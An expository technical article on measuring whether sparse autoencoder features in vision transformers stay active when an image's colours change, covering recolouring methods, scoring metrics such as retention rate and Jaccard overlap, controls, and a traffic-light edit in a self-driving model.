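# Colour invariance of sparse autoencoder features in vision models

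## Vision encoders, sparse autoencoders and ways to recolour an image

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activity inside a larger network as a short list of active features, drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers who study vision models hope each feature stands for one concept, such as "wheel", "fur" or "red". A feature is colour-invariant if it keeps responding to its object or pattern when the image's colours change but its shapes do not.

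Suppose a researcher has a photograph of a red car on a grey road, with sky and grass behind it. The researcher turns the car blue, then runs both versions through the same vision encoder (a network that turns an image into vectors) and the same sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each entry in the SAE's dictionary, called a latent, is on or off for each version. A latent for wheels ought to stay on, and a latent for red ought to go off. If a latent labelled "car" goes off, it may have been a latent for red cars all along, or it may have reacted to something else that the edit disturbed. Telling these apart requires knowing how the encoder handles colour, what makes a latent count as on, and exactly which pixels the edit touched.

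### From pixels to vectors

Many current encoders are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied to image classification in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with P = 16 yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, the red, green and blue values of its pixels, so colour and shape enter the model in the same list of numbers from the first step. One learned linear map turns each patch's numbers into a vector, the patch token, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position.

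The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the "Base" size. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between all the tokens, and a small network then transforms each token separately. Recolouring only the car changes the car's own tokens directly, and through self-attention it can also change the tokens of the road and the sky from the first layer onward.

For tasks that need one vector for the whole image, Dosovitskiy and colleagues added a learned token, the class token, to the start of the sequence and used its final state. The usual substitute is the mean of the patch vectors, which *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses for encoders without a class token.

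Researchers have trained SAEs on both kinds of vector. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used class tokens from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used individual patch vectors from CLIP, an encoder trained on images paired with text, and from DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses SAEs trained on all the tokens of every layer, including the register tokens (extra tokens that don't correspond to a patch) that some DINOv2 models have.

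A patch-level SAE shows where in the image a latent is active, so one can check the car itself. Chiaburu and colleagues get a single value per image by taking the latent's maximum over all patches, which can mislead in a colour test. If a latent for red turns off on the repainted car but there is a red road sign in the background, the maximum comes from the sign and the latent still counts as active.

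### How a sparse autoencoder picks its latents

Let x be a vector of d numbers from the encoder, and let the SAE have n latents, with n usually much larger than d. Stevens and colleagues, for instance, used 24,576 latents, which is 32 for each of the 768 dimensions of a Base-size token. In the notation of Olson and colleagues the SAE first computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc gives one latent's score for x, a weighted sum of the entries of x. The bias b_enc shifts the score, and ReLU sets every negative result to zero. What remains is z, a list of n activations. A latent is on if its entry in z is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input:

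x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the encoder's vector space, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the columns of the active latents, each in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ. Every active latent adds to this penalty, so training favours descriptions with few active latents. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts or colour. If red cars are common in the training images, a single "red car" latent can add less to the penalty than separate "red" and "car" latents, because only one latent has to be active instead of two.

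The penalty has a side effect. As Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study of language models, it pulls all positive activations towards zero, and λ needs tuning before one gets the desired sparsity. They used the TopK variant, which drops the penalty and fixes the number of active latents directly:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

Here b_pre is a learned offset that the decoder adds back, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) applies the same scheme to class tokens of vision encoders, with exactly k latents active for every image.

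A latent in a ReLU SAE turns off when its own score falls to zero, but in a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k highest scores, it can also turn off because other scores rise. Suppose k is 32 and the car latent ranks 31st on the red photograph. Recolouring the car blue removes one latent for red but adds three that outscore the car latent, for blue, glossy paint and a toy-like look. The car latent now ranks 33rd, so the SAE zeroes it even though its score hasn't changed. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this kind of competition as a cause of dead latents, which never activate on any input, and notes milder versions of it in other SAE designs. When recolouring images for a TopK SAE, it is therefore useful to record the scores both before and after the cut.

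Any count of invariant features must also exclude dead latents, because they are inactive before and after every edit. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7 per cent in their largest autoencoder with countermeasures.

### Labels from the most activating images

An SAE's latents have no labels after training. The standard way to label one is to run a large set of images through the encoder and the SAE, rank the images by the latent's activation, and look for what the top-ranked images have in common.

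Looking at the images that activate a latent most catches some mistakes in interpreting it. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP latent that activates for Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not for Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They then looked for an equivalent in DINOv2 and found a latent that activated for their Brazilian pictures. The ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps, so they concluded that it does not reliably detect Brazilian symbols.

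Labelling a latent from its top images fails when those images share more than one property. If the ten images that activate a latent most strongly are all red cars, then "car", "red" and "red car" fit equally well. Adding more top images does not help if the latent activates only on red things, because those images will be red too. Separating the labels requires images of cars in other colours or of red things that are not cars.

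Automating the procedure does not remove the difficulty. Chiaburu and colleagues cut images into a 4 by 4 grid and had a captioning model describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square. A language model then read the captions for five of a latent's top ten images and proposed a concept. To test the concept, a language model used it to predict the latent's activations on the other five top images and on five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Suppose a latent activates only on red cars, but the proposed concept is "car". The five held-out top images also show red cars, and most of the random images will contain no car, so "car" gets a good score. The opposite error, proposing "red car" for a latent that activates on cars of any colour, can score well just as easily if the cars in the top images happen to be red.

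Gao and colleagues describe the same failure in text. One feature in a language model was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that it was active on every "stop" scored highly. In their experience, the problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and features become more specific, which is a reason to expect it in large vision dictionaries too.

An older remedy is to synthesise an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argued that this separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely correlate with those causes. One unit in the paper seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, but a more varied set of synthetic images suggested that it responded to fur texture. The real photographs that activated it included one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. A later paper, *How Well do Feature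 Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could predict which of two occluding squares would change a unit's activation more. They were right 60 per cent of the time with no aid, 67 per cent with synthetic images, and 66 to 67 per cent with alternatives such as ordinary dataset samples. Synthetic images therefore gave people no clear advantage over real ones in predicting the effect of an intervention. To test colour invariance, it seems more direct to change the image's colour and measure the latent's activation.

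### Hue, saturation and lightness

A pixel's red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 1, can be converted to hue, saturation and lightness, which are closer to how people ordinarily describe colour. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, an angle with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation is how far the colour is from grey. Lightness runs from black to white. In the common HSL scheme, with M the largest of the three RGB values and m the smallest, lightness is (M + m)/2 and saturation is (M − m)/(1 − |2 × lightness − 1|). A grey pixel has M = m, so its saturation is zero and its hue is undefined.

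HSL lightness is a poor measure of how bright a colour looks. A common formula for brightness is 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, which gives green the most weight and blue the least. Red car paint with RGB values (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has a brightness of 0.31. Changing it to blue (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) keeps the HSL lightness and saturation the same but lowers the brightness to 0.18. This also changes the contrast between car and road, which a latent for shape might depend on. A paler blue, (0.25, 0.25, 0.8), keeps the brightness at 0.31 but has lower saturation.

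### Five ways to recolour

The table follows four parts of the photograph through each kind of edit.

| Edit | Car | Sky | Grass | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | red | light blue | green | grey |
| Hue rotation by 240° | blue | yellow-green | crimson | grey |
| Swap of red and blue channels | blue | orange | green | grey |
| Greyscale | grey | grey | grey | grey |
| Hue change inside the car's mask | blue | light blue | green | grey |
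| Generative edit, "make the car blue" | blue | probably light blue | probably green | probably grey |

Hue rotation adds the same angle to the hue of every pixel. It leaves saturation, HSL lightness, layout and greys unchanged, but brightness shifts, as in the paint example. It also makes the whole scene look unnatural, since few training photographs show crimson grass. If a car latent stops activating after the rotation, it may be reacting to the surroundings rather than to the car's new colour. How strongly an encoder reacts will depend partly on whether its training included colour changes. Small rotations keep the scene more natural but test invariance over a narrower range of colours.

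A channel swap exchanges two of the three colour values in each pixel. Swapping red and blue mirrors the colour wheel, so green and magenta stay the same while orange and sky blue switch. Cycling all three channels is the same as rotating the hue by 120° or 240°. Swaps are exact and reversible, so they are good for checking a pipeline. However, there are only three (red with green, red with blue, green with blue), and they have the same faults as hue rotation.

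Converting an image to greyscale replaces each pixel's three colour values with its brightness, repeated three times because the encoder expects three channels. This keeps the pattern of light and dark but removes edges between colours of equal brightness, so a red car in front of a dark green hedge can lose part of its outline. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports tests of five encoders on greyscale images, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on an encoder's vectors. The probes became much less accurate at predicting colour, but enough object structure survived for them to still predict object-related properties, including an object's canonical colour, the colour such objects usually have. A latent that stays active for a grey strawberry might therefore still be related to red, because strawberries are usually red.

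Recolouring one masked object leaves the background pixels unchanged, so grass does not turn crimson. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) did this with line drawings in *When to Call an Apple Red*, to compare how people and vision-language models name colours. They filled each object's mask with its usual colour or a counterfactual one, such as blue for a strawberry, and varied the coloured share of the object from 0 to 100 per cent. This produced 20,000 images from 220 objects and 25 plain shapes. A flat fill suits line drawings because they have no shading to destroy. In a photograph it would wipe out highlights and folds, so one changes the hue inside the mask and keeps each pixel's lightness. The mask can still introduce errors. If it misses a strip of a red car's bonnet, the car becomes two-coloured, and even an accurate mask leaves behind the red glow that the paint casts on the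 road.

Generative editing uses an image model to repaint the car, and can change its reflections and glow to match. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built a language-model agent that proposes which attributes a vision model relies on and then tests the proposal, for example by changing the colour of a suit in a photograph and comparing the model's scores. The edited image looks natural, but any pixel may have changed. The generator may alter the wheels, the make of the car or the texture of the road, so one should at least compare the two images outside the car before attributing a change in the vision model's response to colour. The agent also generates new images from scratch, with and without the suspected attribute. Everything else in these images can vary, so the evidence comes from the average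 over many images rather than from any single pair.

In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) select a few dozen SAE latents for a given classification task. They recommend agents of this sort for checking whether a concept tracks colour or shape, but consider them too expensive for a full dictionary. The agents are expensive because each latent needs its own experiments. With rotation, swaps and greyscale, one recoloured copy of a dataset can be used to test all 24,576 latents.

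## How to measure whether a feature survives a colour change

Running a dataset and its recoloured copy through the encoder and the SAE gives each latent two activations per image, one before the edit and one after. There are several ways to score these pairs, and they can disagree about the same latent. For instance, a latent that is on for almost every photograph will look very stable when the colours change, but it would look just as stable if the whole photograph were replaced.

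### Invariance, equivariance and selectivity

Let z_i(x) be the activation of latent i on image x, and let T be a recolouring, so that T(x) is the recoloured image. The latent is invariant to T if

z_i(T(x)) = z_i(x) for every image x.

Invariance is a special case of a broader property, equivariance. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, who built networks with this property for changes of hue, define it as

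Φ(T(x)) = T′(Φ(x)).

Here Φ is a layer of the network and T′ is a fixed operation on the layer's output. If T′ does not change the output, the layer is invariant.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for red cars, one for green cars and one for blue cars, and their activations on a red car are (5, 0, 0). Rotating the hue by 120° turns the car green and changes the activations to (0, 5, 0). Another 120° gives (0, 0, 5). The operation T′ moves each activation to the next latent, so the three latents together are equivariant, although none of them is invariant. Testing the latents one at a time will show that each depends on colour but miss the relation between them.

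Real latents rarely meet the definition of invariance exactly, so we measure how close they come for each colour change T. A latent can be nearly invariant to a 120° hue rotation but not to greyscale conversion.

A latent that has the same activation on every image is perfectly invariant and useless. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, therefore asked for selectivity as well: a good feature responds strongly when the thing it detects is present and weakly when it is absent. A rough measure of selectivity is the base rate,

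G_i = P(z_i(x) > t),

the share of all images on which the latent's activation exceeds a threshold t. A low base rate shows that the latent is selective for something, but not what.

### Four scores

The retention rate is the share of images on which the latent still fires after recolouring, among those on which it fired before:

R_i = P(z_i(T(x)) > t | z_i(x) > t).

If a wheel latent fires on 200 photographs and on 180 of their recoloured versions, its retention rate is 90 per cent.

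Retention doesn't measure how strongly a latent responds. A latent that drops from 5.0 to 1.0 still counts as on, but its relative change, (z_i(T(x)) − z_i(x))/z_i(x), is −80 per cent. If these changes are averaged over several recolourings, a rise for blue can cancel a fall for green. Mei and Ma (2026) avoided this by averaging the absolute changes in their study of reworded prompts for language models, *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*. They also recorded how often a feature changed by more than a threshold and how often those changes went in the same direction. With five variants of a prompt, their settings require at least four changes in the same direction. For five repaintings of the red car, this rule would select a latent that weakens whenever the red disappears and exclude one that rises and falls erratically.

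A third score compares whole sets of latents. If A is the set of latents that are on before the edit and B the set that are on after it, their Jaccard overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If a colour change replaces four of the 32 active latents in a TopK SAE, the two sets share 28 latents out of 36 in total, so the Jaccard overlap is J = 0.78. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) uses this score on a model that reads molecules as strings of text, comparing strings that write the same molecule in a different order. In the earliest layer, the overlap was about 0.97 and the cosine similarity of the activations, which also depends on their strength, was about 0.94. At other depths, the cosine similarity dropped much more than the overlap did because some features stayed on at a different strength.

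Jaccard overlap gives one number per image and does not identify which latents changed. The four replaced latents might be exactly the ones for colour. An overlap of 1 on a repainted car would be a bad sign, because it would mean that no latent had switched on or off for the new colour.

Goodfellow and colleagues divided a local firing rate by a global one. For each unit they took the inputs that activated it most strongly and applied a range of small transformations to them. The local rate L_i is the share of these transformed inputs on which the unit fires. The global rate G_i is its firing rate on random inputs, and the score is

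S_i = L_i / G_i.

Each unit had its own threshold, set so that it fired on about 1 per cent of random inputs. This caps the score at about 100 and means that differences in L_i determine the ranking. The transformations were movements and rotations, not colour changes. In the video version, the transformed inputs were the frames up to five before or after the chosen one, at 60 frames per second. The score rose between the first and second layers of a convolutional deep belief network, from 15.2 to 23.0 for translation and from 10.7 to 19.3 for rotation in depth.

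For recolouring, the retention rate can replace L_i, though it is calculated over every image on which the latent fires, not only those that activate it most strongly. The denominator differs more, because SAE latents have no common firing rate. Some fire on most images and others on one in a thousand.

### Why one score is not enough

Take four latents with these invented rates:

| Latent | Base rate | Retention rate | Firing ratio | Highest possible ratio |
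|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 95% | 9.5 | 10 |
| B | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 10 |
| C | 97% | 98% | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| D | 0.1% | 15% | 150 | 1,000 |

Latents A and B each fire on a tenth of all images. When A fires on an image, it nearly always fires on the recoloured version too. B usually stops firing once the image is recoloured, and is only slightly more likely to fire on the recoloured version than on an image picked at random.

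C has the highest retention rate of the four, at 98 per cent, but it fires on 97 per cent of images anyway, so this is weak evidence that it survives a colour change. The difference of one percentage point could also be chance, since it amounts to two of the 200 test images.

D ranks first by firing ratio, at 150, although it switches off on 85 per cent of the recoloured images. Its retention rate is the same as B's, and its ratio is a hundred times higher only because its base rate is a hundred times lower. D's retention rate is also hard to measure precisely. In a dataset of 50,000 images, D fires on about 50 and still fires on only seven or eight of those after recolouring, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from roughly 8 to 27 per cent.

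A test should therefore report both the retention rate and the firing ratio. Only A does well on both. The test should also measure the base rate on recoloured images as well as on the originals. Suppose a latent for odd colours fires on 2 per cent of ordinary photographs but 60 per cent of hue-rotated ones. Its retention rate will be about 60 per cent even if its firing on the rotated images is unrelated to what the original photographs showed, and dividing by 2 per cent would give a misleadingly high ratio of 30.

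Jaccard overlap needs a baseline for the same reason. To compute it for a single latent, one compares the images on which the latent fires before recolouring with those on which it fires afterwards. Two unrelated random sets have an expected overlap of about 0.05 if each covers 10 per cent of the images, and about 0.94 if each covers 97 per cent. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares the firing patterns of features from different dictionaries, notes that the overlap between random sets routinely falls below its cut-off of 0.1 when features are rare, and checks its results against a baseline that accounts for rarity.

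### Telling "red" from "red car"

A latent for red and a latent for red cars both switch off when a red car turns blue, so recolouring alone cannot distinguish them, however many colours one tries. Distinguishing them requires an object test, which keeps the colour and changes the object. If a red mug replaces the red car, the latent for red stays on and the latent for red cars switches off.

Crossing the two tests, both starting from a red car, gives four outcomes:

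| | Stays on for a red mug | Switches off for a red mug |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays on for a blue car** | Responds to neither change: background, layout, or nearly always on | Colour-invariant: "car" |
| **Switches off for a blue car** | Colour-selective: "red" | Conjunctive: "red car" |

The top left cell can also contain a latent that fires on anything that is either red or a car. It stays on for the blue car because it is a car, and for the red mug because it is red. Testing a blue mug would distinguish this latent, which would turn off, from a latent for the road behind the car, which would still fire.

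Testing a latent on a full grid of objects and colours distinguishes this case from many others. If the rows are five objects and the columns are five colours, a latent for cars fires along one row, a latent for red fires down one column, a latent for red cars fires in a single cell, and a latent for anything that is either a car or red fires along both a row and a column. A latent for warm-coloured cars fires in two or three cells of one row, but would look like a red-car latent if blue were the only other colour tested. Gregor and LeCun (2011), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Invariant Representations*, drew similar maps for the position and orientation of an edge. First-layer units responded to a narrow range of both, while units in the layer above stayed selective for orientation but tolerated a much wider range of positions.

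The object test is the cruder of the two. A mug differs from a car in size, texture and usual surroundings as well as in shape, and no exact operation on pixels turns one into the other, so the test has to average over many pairs. It is easier to vary object and colour independently in coloured line drawings, like those of Nemitz and colleagues, than in photographs.

Both tests can go into one ratio. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, did this for language models, substituting changes of meaning for changes of object and rewordings for recolourings. They took a set of directions A in the model's vector space and measured how far an edit moves the vector along them, ‖AᵀΔz‖², where Δz is the vector after the edit minus the vector before it. Their semantic-to-nuisance ratio divides this quantity for each change of meaning by its mean over rewordings of the same sentence, then averages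 the results. A ratio above 1 means the directions respond more to meaning than to wording.

Across seven language models, directions trained to ignore rewording scored between 1.05 and 2.05. Random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.86, which suggests that rewording moved the vectors further overall than changing the meaning did. The neutral value is therefore the score of a random direction, not 1. Directions trained only to reconstruct changes of meaning from a few active entries, with no loss term for rewording, scored between 0.58 and 1.02, close to random. SAEs may have the same problem because their loss has no term for invariance either, though an ordinary SAE reconstructs activations, not differences between them.

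The equivalent for a single vision latent is its mean squared change in the object test divided by its mean squared change under recolouring. If a car latent falls from 5 to 0 for the mug and from 5 to 4.5 for the blue car, the ratio is 25/0.25 = 100. For a red latent with the opposite pattern, it is 0.01. A latent for red cars falls to zero in both tests and scores 1, but a latent that barely changes in either test can also score 1, so the ratio is useful only alongside the two separate results in the table.

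### Faults in the edited images

Rotating hues can produce colours that a screen cannot display. Lengyel and colleagues shift hue by treating each pixel as a point in a cube with red, green and blue axes and rotating it about the cube's grey diagonal, which moves some points outside the cube. Pure yellow, (1, 1, 0), rotated by 180° becomes (0.33, 0.33, 1.33), and the software has to clip the last value to 1. A duller yellow, (0.78, 0.78, 0.11), becomes the same blue, (0.33, 0.33, 1), so a pattern of those two yellows disappears. A latent that detects the pattern would then switch off because the pattern is gone. Lengyel and colleagues found that such corrections had only a limited effect on their networks, but they may affect single latents more. Rotations by 120° and 240° only permute the three channels, so they never need clipping. For other angles, one can count the clipped pixels and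 drop the images with the most, or rotate the hue in HSL, which stays inside the cube.

HSL rotation still makes the blue car darker than the red one. To check whether this loss of brightness switched the latent off, one can darken the red paint from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to about (0.46, 0.06, 0.06), which matches the blue paint's brightness. If the latent also switches off for the dark red car, the change in hue may not have been the cause.

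The encoder may have seen nothing like crimson grass in training, so a latent may also change because the image is unfamiliar. Olson and colleagues trained classifiers on the SAE features of ImageNet photographs, tested them on pencil sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes, and concluded that the features generalise. This is some evidence that SAE features cope with unfamiliar styles, but little evidence about any single latent, because a classifier can do well with many of its inputs missing. Recolouring everything except the car is a more direct check. If the car latent switches off while the car is still red, it was reacting to the surroundings.

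### Faults in the scoring

A latent's retention rate depends on the threshold t. With the usual threshold of zero, which *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also uses, even very faint activations count. A latent that falls from 5.0 to 0.3 survives at a threshold of zero but not at 0.5. Recomputing the rates at a few thresholds, such as zero and 10 per cent of the latent's maximum, shows whether the conclusion depends on the threshold.

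In some SAEs, the activation threshold depends on the other images in the batch. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained SAEs on CLIP that keep only the highest activations across a batch, so a bright, busy image can push a plainer image's activations below the threshold. If the original images are processed in one batch and the recoloured ones in another, a latent can switch off because the other images in the batch changed. Using one fixed threshold for all images avoids this.

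The next choice is whether to score whole images or individual patches. Scoring each patch separately avoids the error in which a red road sign keeps a red latent active after the car is recoloured blue, but it introduces another error, as an experiment by Ro and colleagues shows. For each latent, they took the five images that activated it most and cut two crops from each, shifted by one patch. Where the crops overlap, their patches are identical pixel for pixel, so the crops differ only in the positions of those patches and in the strip at the border. They then measured how far the latent's activation had to move across the grid of patches to turn one crop's activation map into the other's.

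Most latents stayed in place, but a distinct group moved to other patches. For a latent in that group, comparing the same patch before and after recolouring would show a loss, but any slight change of context can cause the same loss. It is safer to score such a latent over the whole car, counting it as on if any patch inside the car's mask activates it. Ro and colleagues' score would not work as a test of colour because it rescales each activation map to add up to one, so a latent that lost half its activation on every patch would still get a perfect score.

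The SAE can also fail on recoloured images. It learned to reconstruct the vectors of ordinary photographs, and if it reconstructs the vectors of recoloured images badly, its active latents do not reliably show what the encoder represents. One should therefore compare the reconstruction error before and after the edit. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a vision model for which this measure is misleading. A single direction held 96 per cent of the variance in the model's vectors, and the SAE reproduced that direction easily, so the total error was only 0.013, but the error on the remaining variance was 0.34. If recolouring raised the error on the remaining variance to 0.50, the total would rise only to 0.019, and the damage would be easy to miss.

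A retention rate includes only images on which the latent fired before the edit. In some of these, the activation was barely above the threshold, and almost any edit will push a few of them below it. The edit will also push some images from just below the threshold to above it, but the retention rate leaves these out, so it overstates the effect of colour. Starting only from the strongest images, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, understates the effect, because their activations must fall a long way to drop below the threshold. Reporting retention separately for weak, medium and strong activations reveals both biases, as does counting the images on which the latent fires only after recolouring.

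Choosing latents by their scores creates a similar bias. Among the hundred most colour-dependent latents out of 24,576, some will be there by luck, and their scores will shrink on new images. Mei and Ma chose features on five variants of each prompt and then checked them on ten others. Features they chose only for large changes moved in the expected direction 82 per cent of the time in one model and 79 per cent in the other. Requiring consistent changes as well raised this to 88 and 87 per cent. Colour latents likewise need one set of images for choosing them and another for reporting their rates.

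### A colourless change and a random dictionary

Many of these problems also affect edits that have nothing to do with colour, so a slight blur, a shift of the crop or some grey noise makes a good control. If a latent keeps firing on 60 per cent of recoloured images and 62 per cent of blurred ones, it is fragile, and there is little reason to call it colour-dependent. There would be more reason to if it kept firing on 95 per cent of the blurred images.

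The comparison is fair only if the two edits are equally large, and pixel distance is a poor measure of size. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, made two kinds of altered image for 77 output units of an image classifier. Images designed to silence a unit were at an average pixel distance of 72 from the image that activated it most, and reduced its activation by 111 per cent, to below zero. Images designed to preserve the activation reduced it by only 34 per cent, even though they were much further away, at a distance of 271.

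It seems better to match the edits by how far they move the encoder's vector, for example by increasing the blur until it moves the vector as far, on average, as the recolouring does. Ahtesham and Zhong used a control of this type inside language models. Subtracting the directions they had identified as carrying a change of meaning moved the model's predictions back towards those for the original sentence, while subtracting inactive directions of the same length had almost no effect. Matching by vector distance also has a drawback, because if recolouring hardly moves the vector, the matching blur will be so weak that nearly every latent survives it. Reporting one control matched in pixels and another matched in the encoder's vectors covers both cases.

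Comparing the SAE with a random dictionary tests whether a result depends on what the SAE has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on language models while holding some of the SAEs' weights at or near random values. These SAEs came close to ordinary ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well automatic explanations fit the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits of the model. In a separate experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. Good reconstruction of the recoloured images therefore does not guarantee that the latents mean anything.

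Their frozen-encoder control is the most relevant to a colour test. It fixes the autoencoder's encoder at random weights, which determine what each latent responds to, and trains only the thresholds and the decoder. The retention rate of these latents shows how stable an arbitrary direction in the vision encoder's space is. If random latents keep firing on 85 per cent of recoloured images and trained latents with the same base rates do so on 87 per cent, the stability comes almost entirely from the vision encoder rather than the dictionary.

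A further check is to retrain the SAE from a different random start and compare the share of colour-invariant latents in the two dictionaries. The shares should ideally be similar, but one can't expect the latents themselves to be the same. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that only 29 per cent of the active features in its standard vision SAEs had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.7) in an SAE trained from another start.

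### How the cut-off sets the percentage

The share of latents that count as colour-invariant depends on the cut-off chosen for the retention rate. If, out of 1,000 latents, 100 have a retention rate above 90 per cent, 250 above 80 per cent and 500 above 60 per cent, the share is 10, 25 or 50 per cent, and the data give no reason to prefer one cut-off over the others. Excluding latents like C requires a second cut-off, for the firing ratio, which changes the share again.

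The number of colours tested also matters. If a latent has a retention rate of 90 per cent for each of six recolourings and the losses are independent, it survives all six on only 53 per cent of images. The same measurements can therefore give very different counts of invariant latents, depending on whether the criterion is average retention or retention under every colour tested.

Some distributions have a natural cut-off. Ro and colleagues' scores for spatial stability had one large peak at the stable end and separate peaks at the unstable end, so they split the latents into two groups. If retention rates cluster near 0 and 100 per cent, moving the cut-off from 60 to 80 per cent changes little. If the rates are spread evenly, any single cut-off is arbitrary, and a plot of all the rates is more informative.

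A high share of invariant latents is not necessarily good. Goodfellow and colleagues scored some of their networks by the mean of the top 20 per cent of units, because a network may use different units to represent different properties. A network that represents position, orientation and identity separately would score badly if every unit had to be invariant to every change. Similarly, if an SAE has separate latents for "car" and "red", the red latents should fail the colour test, and including them in the average would penalise the SAE for separating colour from object identity.

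### Searching for the changes a unit ignores

All of these scores start from a recolouring that the researcher has chosen. Tausani and colleagues' method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, works in the other direction and looks for whatever changes a unit happens to tolerate. It starts from a reference image that activates the unit strongly. An image generator turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the lists over many rounds with two goals. The picture should be as different as possible from the reference at some chosen stage of the network, and the unit's activation should stay as close as possible to its original value:

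maximise ‖a(x) − a(x_ref)‖ and minimise |u(x) − u(x_ref)|,

where a(x) is the list of activations at the chosen stage (or the pixels themselves) and u(x) is the activation of the unit. Neither goal mentions colour.

For the 77 output units, each representing an object category such as "cup", maximising the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it at a middle layer mostly changed texture and colour, and maximising it at a late layer changed viewpoint or the number of objects. The pictures differed more from the reference in pixels than rotated, shifted or rescaled copies did, but they changed the units' responses much less than the most extreme of those copies. Testing only such standard transformations would therefore have underestimated how much change the units tolerate.

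Colour varied in the search results even though the search did not target it, which suggests that these units ignore a good deal of colour variation. That is plausible for cups. The search does not measure how much variation they ignore, since colour and texture change together in the pictures it finds, and the descriptions are the researchers' own rough labels. Finding ten odd-coloured cups that activate a unit also doesn't show how often the unit stays active when a cup changes from white to green. If the search finds no such cups, the unit does not necessarily depend on colour, because the algorithm may have reached the required distance by changing something else.

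"Invariant" also has a looser meaning here. The pictures that preserved the activation still lowered it by 34 per cent on average, which would usually pass as survival under a retention rate but fail a strict limit on relative change. Each unit also needs its own optimisation, so the method suits a few dozen latents better than a dictionary of 24,576. A sensible approach is to score the whole dictionary with chosen recolourings, then search around the latents that look invariant in case they fail on a colour that nobody tried.

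## Testing features on altered versions of the same image

No published study seems to have recoloured a collection of images and counted how many latents in a whole dictionary stay active. The closest experiment is a colour edit in a driving model. Other experiments altered an object's size or an image's style or sharpness, and several could become colour tests with only small changes.

### A traffic light turned from green to red

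*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) examines a model that selects a trajectory from camera images, the car's past motion and its intended route. To test whether the SAE's latents respond to what is in front of the car, the researchers edited the front camera image while keeping the motion and route fixed. In one scene, they changed green traffic lights to red. A small set of latents shifted strongly, and the selected trajectory changed from driving forward to stopping.

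Changing only the traffic lights and holding the other inputs fixed rules out the possibility that a latent is tracking the car's motion instead. Cars mostly move forward at green lights, so a motion latent could have top-activating images full of green lights, but its activation would not change when only the lights change.

The researchers divided each latent's change by its standard deviation σ_i,

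(z_i(T(x)) − z_i(x)) / σ_i,

and showed the five latents with the largest changes. The division puts strong and weak latents on one scale, but it also favours rare ones. Suppose two latents both go from 0 to 1 after the edit, and 1 is their activation whenever they are on. If the first is on for half of all images, its standard deviation is 0.5 and it scores 2. If the second is on for one image in a thousand, its standard deviation is about 0.03 and it scores about 32.

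Any edit, even an irrelevant one, produces a list of the five latents that changed most, and that list omits every latent that stayed the same. Repainting a parked car in the same scene would give a baseline. The researchers did make a second edit, adding a stop sign, which shifted the latents differently and shortened the predicted movement of the car being driven. This suggests that the latents respond to the content of an edit, not just to the presence of one.

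It is less clear that these features respond to colour. On most traffic lights the red lamp is at the top and the green one at the bottom, so a realistic edit from red to green also moves the bright spot. Painting the bottom lamp red would separate colour from position. Traffic lights are also an unusual case because their colour determines what the driver has to do. Keeping that information helps a driving model much more than keeping the colour of a parked car.

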